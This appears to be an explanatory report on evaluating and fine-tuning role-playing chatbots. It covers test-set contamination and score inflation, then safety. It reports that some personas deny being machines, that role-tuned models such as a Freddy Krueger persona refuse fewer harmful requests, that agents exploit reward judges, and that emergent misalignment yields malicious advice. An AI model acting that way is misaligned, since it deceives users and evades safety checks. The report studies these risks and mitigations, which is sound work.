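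Training an agent to imitate the test set's good replies does the most damage, because the agent can then repeat them without having learned anything about the character. Suppose an agent trained on 100 of the Harry Potter test set's 149 scenes, and now gets 95% of them right but only 70% of the other 49. Its score on the whole set is 87%, and a reader who sees only that score can't tell that the agent does worse on scenes it didn't train on.

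Using a test set in training is a case of contamination, the presence of test material or close copies of it in the training data. Contamination often happens by accident, and deleting exact copies doesn't always remove it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by AI agents, points out that a search for matching text misses paraphrased test items. It also describes leaks that involve no copying, such as when samples from one source end up in both the training and test sets. Role-play data is especially prone to this because two scenes from one novel share characters, quarrels and turns of phrase, even if they have no sentence in common.

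The test set can also supply preference pairs. DPO trains the agent to rank the two replies in each pair correctly, so asking it to rank them again proves very little. Having it write its own replies to the same scenes is a better test, since DPO can improve the ranking without improving the writing. But the agent has been trained on those scenes, so it will probably do better on them than on others.

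If the test set is used to train a reward model instead, the agent may never see the test replies. It receives only scores for its own replies, perhaps in quite different scenes, so it has less opportunity to memorise. But the reward model was trained on the test labels, so its accuracy on them is no longer informative. It also can't fairly grade the finished agent. For example, an agent trained on CharacterRM's scores could score higher on CharacterEval, which CharacterRM also grades, by exploiting CharacterRM's mistakes.

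Finally, a developer can train on other data, save versions of the agent along the way (checkpoints) and keep the one with the best test score. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits about the test set, while 149 two-way labels can hold 149 bits. But this choice can still inflate the reported score by several points.

### The best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each of which would pick the better reply 70% of the time over an unlimited supply of scenes. The developer scores them on 149 independent scenes, with one pair per scene. Each score has a standard error of

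$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{149}} \approx 0.0375$$

or 3.75 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So the best checkpoint will look about 7 points better than it is, at 77%.

The choice doesn't make the agent any worse. It is still right 70% of the time, but the developer reports 77%.

Checkpoints usually do differ in quality, so part of the lead is real. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 8 points above the average. The real share of this lead is $2^2/(2^2 + 3.75^2) \approx 22\%$, so choosing by test score still improves true accuracy, but by a little under 2 points rather than 8.

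The 7-point figure also assumes that the checkpoints make their mistakes independently, which checkpoints from one training run don't. If they all fail the same scenes, their scores rise and fall together and there is less luck to select. When the scores of any two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is about

$$1.87 \times 3.75 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured such correlations for fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model. They were 0.94 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.40 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On 149 scenes, these values would give an inflation of 1.7 and 5.4 points. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for role-playing agents.

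Averaging a small test with a large one doesn't remove the problem. In the same family of Qwen models, the average of GSM8K and MMLU had a correlation of only 0.46 between models. GSM8K has less than a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so its scores are noisier, and it accounted for 91% of the noise in the average. If a developer averaged accuracy on the 149 Harry Potter scenes with accuracy on 3,250 other items, and all the items were equally noisy, the Harry Potter scenes would account for about 96% of the noise.

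Companies can make the same kind of choice on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which on the Arena's scale is enough to win 64% of the time against an equally good model. The paper also reports an experiment on the real site in which a company could gain even by submitting identical or nearly identical variants, so human votes don't protect against selection.

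Yang and Chen use Meta's reported 27 private variants of Llama 4 as an example of how far such a search can go. Across a range of plausible correlations between variants, a company that tests 27 related variants needs the same winning margin as one that tests between 5 and 19 independent ones. Even without hidden testing, many leaderboard gaps are too small to show that the higher model is better. This was true of 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

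### Asking the same test set again and again

Choosing from 20 finished checkpoints is a fairly mild form of test set reuse because the developer looks at the scores only once. More often, a developer looks at a score, changes the prompt or the training, and tests again. Each new version depends on the earlier results, so the errors can build up much faster.

As an extreme case, suppose someone who knows nothing about Harry submits 101 lists of random guesses, each picking one of two replies for the 149 scenes. About half the lists will score above 50% by luck. The guesser reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 101 lists for each scene. Each adjusted list is right on about 53.3% of these scenes, and the majority vote is right on about 74%. On new scenes, the vote would be right 50% of the time. A developer who runs a long search over prompts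 and settings, guided by the same test scores, does a weaker version of this without intending to.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces an algorithm for machine learning competitions that reveals less about the test set. It reports a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Most of the random lists wouldn't, so the guesser couldn't tell which ones to reverse. But the margin also hides small real improvements. With 149 scenes, a margin of one standard error would hide any gain below 3.75 points.

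The Ladder also needs a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to keep the Ladder's error within $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $M/\varepsilon^3$, where $M$ is the number of accounts a competitor holds. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many items, and five colleagues who each keep a separate best score need about five times as many as one person.

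Thresholdout, an algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), protects the held-out data with random noise. When a developer asks how accurate an agent is, the algorithm compares the agent's accuracy on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the held-out figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget, $B$. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

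The method relies on differential privacy, a limit on how much any single item can affect the answers. Changing one held-out item can make a given set of answers at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely, where

$$\epsilon = \frac{2B}{\sigma n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of held-out items and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. With 149 scenes, a budget of 10 and a noise setting of 5 points ($\sigma = 0.05$), $\epsilon$ is about 2.7. That gives hardly any protection, because one scene could make some answers about 15 times as likely. With 4,000 scenes, $\epsilon$ would be 0.1, which is much better. Reaching 0.1 with only 149 scenes would take a noise setting of 134 points on a 0–100 scale.

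Larger test sets also remain useful for disproportionately longer. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false leads a reusable held-out set can handle grows with the square of its size, so a set with ten times as many items can handle about a hundred times as many false leads. Datasets the size of CharacterBench benefit from this. The Harry Potter set is smaller, and the only practical way to protect it is to check the score very rarely.

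### Practising for the kind of question

An agent can prepare for a test without seeing any of its items. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the title phrase for any training that draws on knowledge of what a test will ask. They show that such training distorts comparisons between models, though they don't regard it as cheating. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After every model received the same extra training on similar questions, the older models caught up and no significant difference remained.

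*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports the same pattern in models fine-tuned for mathematics. Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model initially beat the original by an average of 27 points. After the original and the fine-tuned versions were all trained on the test's questions, with the answer to only one example, the gap almost vanished. Some models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning kept a lead, so fine-tuning can teach more than familiarity with a test.

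*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides an example closer to role-play. Its benchmark, ZhenhuanBench, contains questions about polite but hostile remarks in the Chinese palace drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark hints that the child isn't his. Some questions are multiple choice, with four possible intentions to choose from, for example. Others require the model to describe in its own words how each listener reacts.

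Training on expert readings of the drama raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the multiple-choice questions from 36.8% to 67.0%, but its score on the free-text questions rose only from 26.9 to 27.4. Most of what it learned evidently didn't help it write its own answers. But it also improved on six other tests of sarcasm and implied meaning, in Chinese and English, so it had learned more than the format.

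An agent trained on the Harry Potter pairs could improve in the same lopsided way. Practice at recognising the better of two short replies might raise its score on any test with that format but do little for its conversations. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends giving every model the same relevant training before comparing them. Here, a developer could train a second agent on the same number of pairs about another character, then test both agents on Harry's scenes. If both improved equally, the first agent would have learned how to do the task but not much about Harry.

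### When the model already knows the books

Famous characters cause a problem even if the developer never uses the test set, because the model may have memorised the books they come from. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They found that most models hadn't memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost completely. Given only the first few words, it produced a nearly perfect copy.

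A model can't answer the Harry Potter test set by reciting lines from the book. But if it has memorised the book, it can still use what Harry does next, what he is hiding and whom he will later forgive, without relying on the profile in the prompt. A good score then shows that the model can play Harry, but it may not be able to play a character that a user has just invented.

One way to measure this effect is to hide or change the names. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (2024) used anonymous prompts to limit what models could recall from memory. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the character's name with a placeholder in CharacterEval, then restored it in the replies before scoring them. Kang and colleagues instead renamed the characters in 508 of their questions in two different ways, keeping the dialogue and relationships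 the same.

| Test | Model | Original names | Hidden or changed names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CharacterEval, character consistency (1–5) | GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.25 | 3.23 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| ZhenhuanBench, accuracy | Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9% | 58.2% |
| | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 36.2% | 32.5% |
| | Qwen3-8B, trained on the drama | 63.4% | 64.1% |

Peng and Chen conclude that hiding names lowers performance, but on CharacterEval the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-4o. Their method also leaves many clues to the character's identity. When the agent plays Harry, for example, the prompt still mentions Ron and Hermione, and almost any model could guess that their friend is Harry. The small changes in the table are therefore weak evidence that memory doesn't matter.

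Changing all the names had a much larger effect on Qwen3.8-Max, which lost almost 10 points. Even that drop may understate how much the model relied on memory, since it could recognise a well-known line whoever speaks it. The trained 8-billion-parameter model lost no points, although it had learned from the same drama with the original names. This suggests that training on a famous story can teach something that doesn't depend on recognising the names. However, ZhenhuanBench tests understanding, and the same may not hold for playing a character.

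*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores for this purpose. One measures how similar a model's replies are with and without the character's name, and the other measures whether the reply without the name still matches what the character said. A test needs both because a model could give the same wrong answer both times. On English novels, Qwen3-8B scored 8.67 out of 10 for similarity but 7.52 for matching the character.

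A more reassuring study found little difference between models' scores on famous characters and on invented ones. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, wrote equally detailed profiles for 109 famous characters and 102 invented ones. On PersonaGym, an interview test with a five-point scale, the famous characters scored at most 0.07 points higher. On CoSER's test the invented ones scored slightly higher, but the difference was significant for only one of the five models.

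*FURINA* (2025), another role-play benchmark, found larger gaps in favour of established characters. In English, DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.5 on them and 26.4 on invented ones. There were only five characters of each kind per language, so the invented ones may have been harder to play. But the gap for Qwen3-235B grew from 3.5 points to 12.4 when the model reasoned before answering, and the difficulty of the characters can't easily explain that increase because the characters were the same. Reasoning may lead a model to draw more on what it learned in training and less on the profile.

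Profile length probably explains some of the disagreement. Jun and colleagues' profiles average about 600 words, and they caution that familiarity might matter more with thinner ones. The Harry Potter annotations are thin, so a model is likely to rely on its memory of the books.

The safest test uses stories that no model can have read. For *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 20 short stories published that year and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts. They kept only stories that none of their models could continue or identify from text with the names masked. Published stories stop being a safe test once newer models train on them, so a developer would have to repeat this check for each new model.

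### How to use the labels and still have a test

A developer who wants to train on character labels should split the data before training. All the scenes with one character should go on the same side of the split, along with everything else from the same book or series. Otherwise, the agent could learn Snape's habits from a training scene and get credit for them in a test scene. The Harry Potter set can't be split by character, because every reply is Harry's. Splitting it by book would keep neighbouring scenes together, but it would only test whether the agent can play Harry in another book.

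Kang and colleagues' split has a similar limit. Their training and hidden questions come from different episodes of the same drama, with the same cast. The hidden questions therefore measure how well a model understands new episodes, but other tests are needed to measure whether it can understand new people. Kang and colleagues also had a small model try to answer each multiple-choice question from the options alone, and rewrote any question it could solve. Role-play datasets could use the same precaution, which removes clues that would otherwise reward a model for spotting the odd one out.

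The developer should choose checkpoints on one set of data and keep a separate, sealed set to score only once, after making every choice. This keeps the final score from being inflated by selecting a checkpoint that scored well by luck, or by gradually fitting choices to the test data through repeated testing. Ideally, someone outside the team keeps the sealed set, and the developer reports how many versions they tried. If a disappointing result leads to more training, the sealed set has become a validation set, and the next version needs a new sealed set.

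The Harry Potter set is too small to measure accuracy precisely, even if none of its scenes are used in training. Measuring an accuracy of about 70% to within 5 points takes around 320 independent scenes, more than twice as many as the set contains. Testing on a copy of each held-out scene with the names changed would also help show how much of the score comes from memory of the books. These copies wouldn't count toward the 320, since they test the same situations.

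The final test also needs a different judge from the one that supplied the reward, preferably one built on another model and trained on other labels. Otherwise, the agent gets credit for exploiting the first judge's mistakes. Changing the judge can also show whether a result depends on one model's biases. Kang and colleagues graded the free-text answers with both their usual judge, Qwen3.8-Max, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two judges ranked 34 configurations almost identically, with a correlation of 0.985. But such agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because both judges may overrate the same stock phrases.

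The last step is to have people who know the character compare new replies from the trained agent with replies from the same agent before training, without knowing which is which. This catches mistakes that the judges share, and it doesn't depend on what annotators thought of ChatGPT's replies in 2023. About 200 comparisons, each on a different scene, give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for the trained agent. Some scenes should come late in conversations that the agent helped write, since a fixed scene can't show how it handles its own earlier mistakes.

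## When does staying in character do harm?

Sometimes the reply most faithful to the character is the wrong one to send, because the person reading it is a real user and not another character. The Harry Potter test set has no examples of this. Every line addressed to Harry comes from someone in the books, so the set doesn't include, for example, a user asking him whether he is a language model.

### Three awkward conversations

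Annotators who judge only fidelity would often pick different replies from annotators who judge only safety. A thoughtful author might write a reply that neither group would have asked for.

| Situation | Best reply for fidelity | Best reply for safety | What a thoughtful author might write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user sincerely asks Snape whether they are talking to a machine | Snape sneers and says he is a Potions master | A plain statement that this is an AI | The plain statement, then an offer to go on with the scene |
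| A user tells Snape they no longer want to live | Contempt for self-pity | Concern, with details of a crisis line | The scene stops, and the reply is kind, direct and includes the crisis line |
| A user asks a villain how to make a real poison | The villain explains with relish | A refusal | The villain boasts and threatens but gives no usable method |

Honesty and staying in character conflict most directly when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Shea and Yu warned in 2023 that a chatbot with a human persona has an incentive to deny being a bot, because admitting it would almost certainly contradict the persona. Role-play benchmarks add to this incentive. CharacterEval, for example, marked GPT-3.5 down for answering that it was just an AI assistant. That penalty is usually fair, because a user who asked for Snape doesn't want disclaimers. But a reward model trained on such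 scores would probably also penalize an honest answer to a user who sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a machine.

Sincerity is also hard to detect. Harry might insult Snape by asking whether he is even human, and the right reply would be an insult in return. A lonely user could type the same words as a sincere question after three weeks of conversation.

Snape's coldness made him fun to talk to until the user became distressed. Making him kinder within the story isn't enough, because a kind Snape would still send the user to the school nurse, who doesn't exist. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a newspaper report about a 14-year-old boy who became obsessed with an AI character before he died by suicide. The paper adds that no definitive evidence links the AI to his death, but the case shows how much such a character can matter to a user.

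The conflict over the poison is smaller than it seems, because novels seldom contain working instructions. A villain who stays vague is at least as close to the book as one who gives quantities. The conflict becomes real if a judge rewards specific, knowledgeable replies, or if the only safe reply in the training data is a refusal that sounds nothing like the villain.

Training can turn a small preference for the unsafe reply into a strong habit. Suppose the starting model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time, and the reward model scores an in-character answer 0.8 higher than a refusal. Under the best policy, the odds of answering are

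$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\; e^{0.8/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.4$, the agent answers 13% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it answers 98% of the time. The reward model doesn't have to give any credit for harm. It is enough that refusals score badly for style.

### What the law requires

US states have started to regulate some of these conversations. As of September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

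For a role-playing agent, the most important difference between the laws is whether they only require a notice or also limit what the chatbot may claim about itself. The table draws on the texts of the California and Washington laws and, for Oregon, on *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

| Law | Starts | Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Limits on claiming to be human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
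| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; also for known minors | None |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; also for likely minors | None |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | At the start and every three hours (every hour for minors) | For all users, even when they ask |
| California, SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 | For children, repeated in long conversations | For children |

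SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), puts the duty to disclose on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot, and doesn't require the character to admit to being a machine. A company could apparently comply by placing a clear banner above the chat, even if Snape insists below it that he is a man. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the act gives no guidance on how to apply the "reasonable person" test. Someone who has just written Snape's profile is unlikely to be misled, but a user who finds him through a link might be.

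Washington's rule conflicts with a pure fidelity reward much more directly. The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or producing any output that conflicts with the notice. Read literally, that could cover a lot of ordinary role-play. For example, a machine can't truthfully say the PersonaChat line "i was born in london". The words "reasonable measures" probably leave room for lines that everyone understands as fiction. But a fidelity reward encourages a chatbot to flatly deny being a machine when someone sincerely asks, which is exactly what the law targets.

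California will have a similar rule for children. Under Adam's Law, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces as *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. If Harry tells a child that he misses his parents, the act doesn't settle whether the chatbot has claimed to have an emotion or only told a story about a boy who has one. A cautious company might therefore make its characters rather flat.

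SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new protections for children don't start until 1 July. If so, California will have weaker rules for minors for six months.

All of these laws require some form of crisis protocol for distressed users. SB 243 bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Oregon's law also requires a further response, based on clinical best practice, if the user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Adam's Law will require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is less strict.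 If the threat is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

Whether these rules apply depends on the product. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts video game characters who can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. So a Snape chatbot may be exempt in a game about potions but not in a companion app.

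Other laws restrict particular roles. Tennessee bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to the law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). An agent playing a psychiatrist could break this law by staying in character. The rules are still changing. New York, which has required crisis referrals and regular AI notices since November 2025, enacted wider limits on chatbot behaviour with children in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

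### Does learning a role weaken refusals?

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each to play one character from the RoleBench dataset. In one of their examples, the playful manner of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, carried over into a harmful answer.

The models' average role-play score, which measures word overlap with reference replies, rose from 19.6 to 27.3. But the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 98.5% to 74.8% on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 such requests.

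Refusal rates depended heavily on the character. The model that learned to play Queen Catherine still refused 94% of harmful requests, and the one that played Stephen Hawking refused 89%. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 45%, and the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger refused 24%.

Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so any new dataset might have caused some of the average fall. But that would hardly explain the 70-point gap between Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger, so the content of the role evidently matters.

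GPT-4o judged only whether each model had rejected the request, not whether its answer was dangerous. If a model playing Gaston responds to a question about explosives by admiring his own biceps, it hasn't refused, but it also hasn't helped anyone build a bomb. The figures therefore show how often the models failed to refuse, and they probably overstate how often the villains gave useful instructions.

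The effect of a fidelity reward could be larger or smaller than this. Zhao and colleagues used plain imitation, with no reward model and no KL penalty. In RLHF, the penalty would keep the agent closer to a starting model that refuses, while a reward that favours in-character answers would move it further away. The earlier calculation shows how much the outcome depends on $\beta$. Their models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

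Role-play training didn't weaken every defence. Zhao and colleagues also tried five jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. After training on ten of the roles, Llama resisted 46% of these attacks, down from 79%. But Qwen2.5-7B's resistance rose slightly, from 46% to 47%, and Gemma 2 9B's rose from 30% to 36%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training made the models worse at reading the coded text that some of the attacks rely on, which would explain the increases without any improvement in judgment.

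### Are models too nice to play villains?

Writers have the opposite complaint, that safety training has made models bad at playing bad people. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from CoSER's books, 200 at each of four moral levels. An LLM judge looked for inconsistencies with each character's traits and rated their severity from 1 to 5. The score was

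$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severity ratings, $D_m$ is the highest of them, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks.

| Moral level | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. Models apparently have more trouble with selfishness than with the further step to malice.

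In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a hostile, tense exchange of smiles and hints in which Maeve is a capable manipulator. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two trade insults and threats, and its Maeve manipulated poorly, giving away valuable information for nothing.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models, and some of their results don't fit it well. They describe the Claude models as having strong safety training, yet Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on villains than any Claude model. If safety training were the only cause, villains described as loyal should also have lost fewer points than those described as manipulative or cruel, but they lost more on average (3.74, compared with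 3.39 and 3.33).

Another explanation is that schemers are hard to write. A manipulative character has to want one thing, say another and keep track of what everyone else believes. Francis Begbie, the violent thug in *Trainspotting*, was among the easiest villains, with an average penalty of 1.29. His low penalty fits both explanations, because brawling takes less planning than deceit and safety training may target deceit more specifically.

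Part of the 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains could also come from the scoring formula, if the villains spoke less. The formula's bonus for four extra turns of dialogue is about as large as the gap. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would be a better test of whether the training causes the gap.

Whatever the cause, a fidelity reward would push an agent to become a more convincing manipulator. That is an improvement when Maeve is manipulating Erawan, but in a one-to-one chat the only person available to manipulate is the user, and an engagement reward would add an incentive to do so. Washington's law addresses one version of this problem by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from faking loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to end a conversation, even if that behavior would suit a possessive character.

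### Can a role spread to the rest of the model?

A developer might train a model to play Snape and then use the same model as a homework helper. If the model has picked up his contempt for slow pupils, it could be contemptuous of students who struggle.

Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to worry. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned.

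Fictional characters may play a part in emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity that strongly influenced the misalignment. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, the kind of training that a fidelity reward would use. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most of the misalignment.

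*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes a way to monitor such changes. They compared a model's internal activity when it showed a trait, such as malice or flattery, with its activity when it avoided the trait, and used the difference to define a direction inside the model. How far fine-tuning moved a model along that direction predicted fairly well how strongly it would show the trait afterwards. A developer could measure an agent's position along the direction before and after training it as Snape, with no character profile in the prompt.

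Fidelity training is less alarming than training on insecure code in one important respect, which is that the character profile gives the model a reason for the bad behaviour. In a comparison by Betley and colleagues, users asked for flawed code for a security class, and the broad misalignment didn't appear. A profile containing "You are playing Snape" similarly lets the model connect the contempt to Snape instead of to itself.

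This protection probably depends on variety. If the training data contains many characters, the model has to use the profile to tell who is contemptuous and who is kind. If every example has the same character, the model can ignore the profile and take on that character's personality. The Harry Potter test set has this weakness, though Harry is a fairly harmless character. Zhao and colleagues' models had it too, because each learned only one role. Freddy Krueger's low refusal rate might therefore reflect a change in the whole model or only the role. Measuring refusals with and without his profile would help distinguish the two.

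### Scoring safety separately

The simplest response to these problems is to score role-play and safety separately. The best evidence for this approach comes from SaRFT, a method Zhao and colleagues designed so that a model can learn a role and still refuse harmful requests.

SaRFT first looks for risky examples in the training data. It calculates how likely the original model is to write each reply under two different prompts. One contains the character's profile, and the other adds unsafe instructions. Each result is compared with $p_0$, the same model's probability without a prompt:

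$$s_{\text{role}} = \log p_{\text{role}} - \log p_0, \qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log p_{\text{unsafe}} - \log p_0$$

A reply counts as risky if $s_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the larger score. Both formulas subtract the same term, so this means the reply was more likely under the unsafe instructions. About 40% of Freddy Krueger's training data was risky by this test, compared with 20% of Stephen Hawking's.

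The model then learns from all the data, but with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the imitation loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ applies only to the risky examples, where it keeps the model's probabilities close to the original model's.

The table gives average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests, for models trained on ten roles.

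| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SaRFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of each model's lost refusals and hardly changed the role-play scores. Fidelity and safety therefore conflict less than one would think from the raw numbers, at least when fidelity is measured by word overlap.

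Much of the benefit came from the penalty rather than the choice of examples. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama's refusal rate still rose to 82.9%, achieving about 70% of the full improvement. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF might therefore also protect refusals somewhat, if $\beta$ isn't too small.

Another method tested, ROSE, leaves the trained model unchanged but alters how it picks words. ROSE restored Llama's refusals almost completely, to 94.5%, but lost more than half of the gain in role-play.

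In reinforcement learning, the natural equivalent is a second reward from a safety judge, but simply adding the two rewards can favor a dangerous reply over a safe one. If each reward runs from 0 to 1, a convincing villain who gives real instructions might get 1.0 for fidelity and 0.2 for safety, a total of 1.2. A stiff refusal might get 0.1 for fidelity and 1.0 for safety, a total of 1.1.

A gate avoids this by giving zero to any reply that fails the safety check and ranks the passing replies by fidelity. The villain who boasts without giving a method would then score higher than both of the others. But the gate needs an accurate safety judge, and CharacterRM would be useless as one because its accuracy on safety pairs was close to chance.

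### Knowing when to leave the role

Some situations call for a rule that overrides the character. An agent could leave the role when a user seems to be in danger, asks it to stop, or sincerely asks whether it is an AI. It would then answer in a plain voice and return to the scene only if that seems right.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because characters in fiction often say they would rather die. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in real danger, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly reacts to 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations it will raise about 11 alarms, and on average only 0.9 of them will be real. The detector is still worth using, though a company that cared only about immersion might reject it, because a missed warning could lead to a death, while an unnecessary message takes up a few seconds of a user's time. It is better to make the interruption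 short and kind, so that the detector can be sensitive without disrupting users much.

An agent can learn such a rule from preference pairs in the same format as the Harry Potter data, but the data needs contrasting pairs. In one pair, Harry tells Snape during a duel that he isn't afraid to die, and the preferred reply stays in character. In another, a user says the same thing but adds that they mean it and that it isn't part of the story, and the preferred reply leaves the role. Without the duel pair, the agent might learn to stop the scene whenever anyone mentions death, and it would then be unable to play most of the seventh book.

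The case for exit rules rests mostly on common sense so far. State laws require crisis protocols, but they don't show which kind of interruption helps. Starting on 1 July 2027, California requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. These counts won't include users whom a chatbot missed, or show whether the referrals helped.

### Giving the author a voice

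Human actors can play murderers because everyone knows the actor and the murderer are different people. A developer can try to give an agent the same separation by telling it that it is an author or actor performing a character.

Telling a model that it is *playing* a character, rather than that it *is* the character, seems to reduce fidelity very little. When Yi and colleagues compared the two wordings, villains scored 2.60 with "playing" and 2.61 with "is", and the differences at the other moral levels were also small. They scored only fidelity, so the comparison doesn't show whether the "playing" wording makes a model safer. Betley and colleagues' security-class experiment is indirect evidence that it might, since it shows that the stated reason for a behaviour can affect how far the behaviour spreads.

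A developer could also build the separation into the reward. The agent would write in two clearly marked parts, one for the character's words and one for an optional note from the agent as author. The fidelity judge would see only the character's words, while the safety judge would see both parts. In the first of the awkward conversations, the agent could use the note to tell the user that they are talking to an AI and still answer Potter as Snape, and the honest answer would no longer lower the fidelity score.

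A developer would still need to check the character's own words, because a "This is an AI" note doesn't help much if Snape denies it in the next line. Some users might also miss the note or think it's part of the story, so the developer would have to test the format with real people, including some who didn't create the character and don't already know it's an AI.
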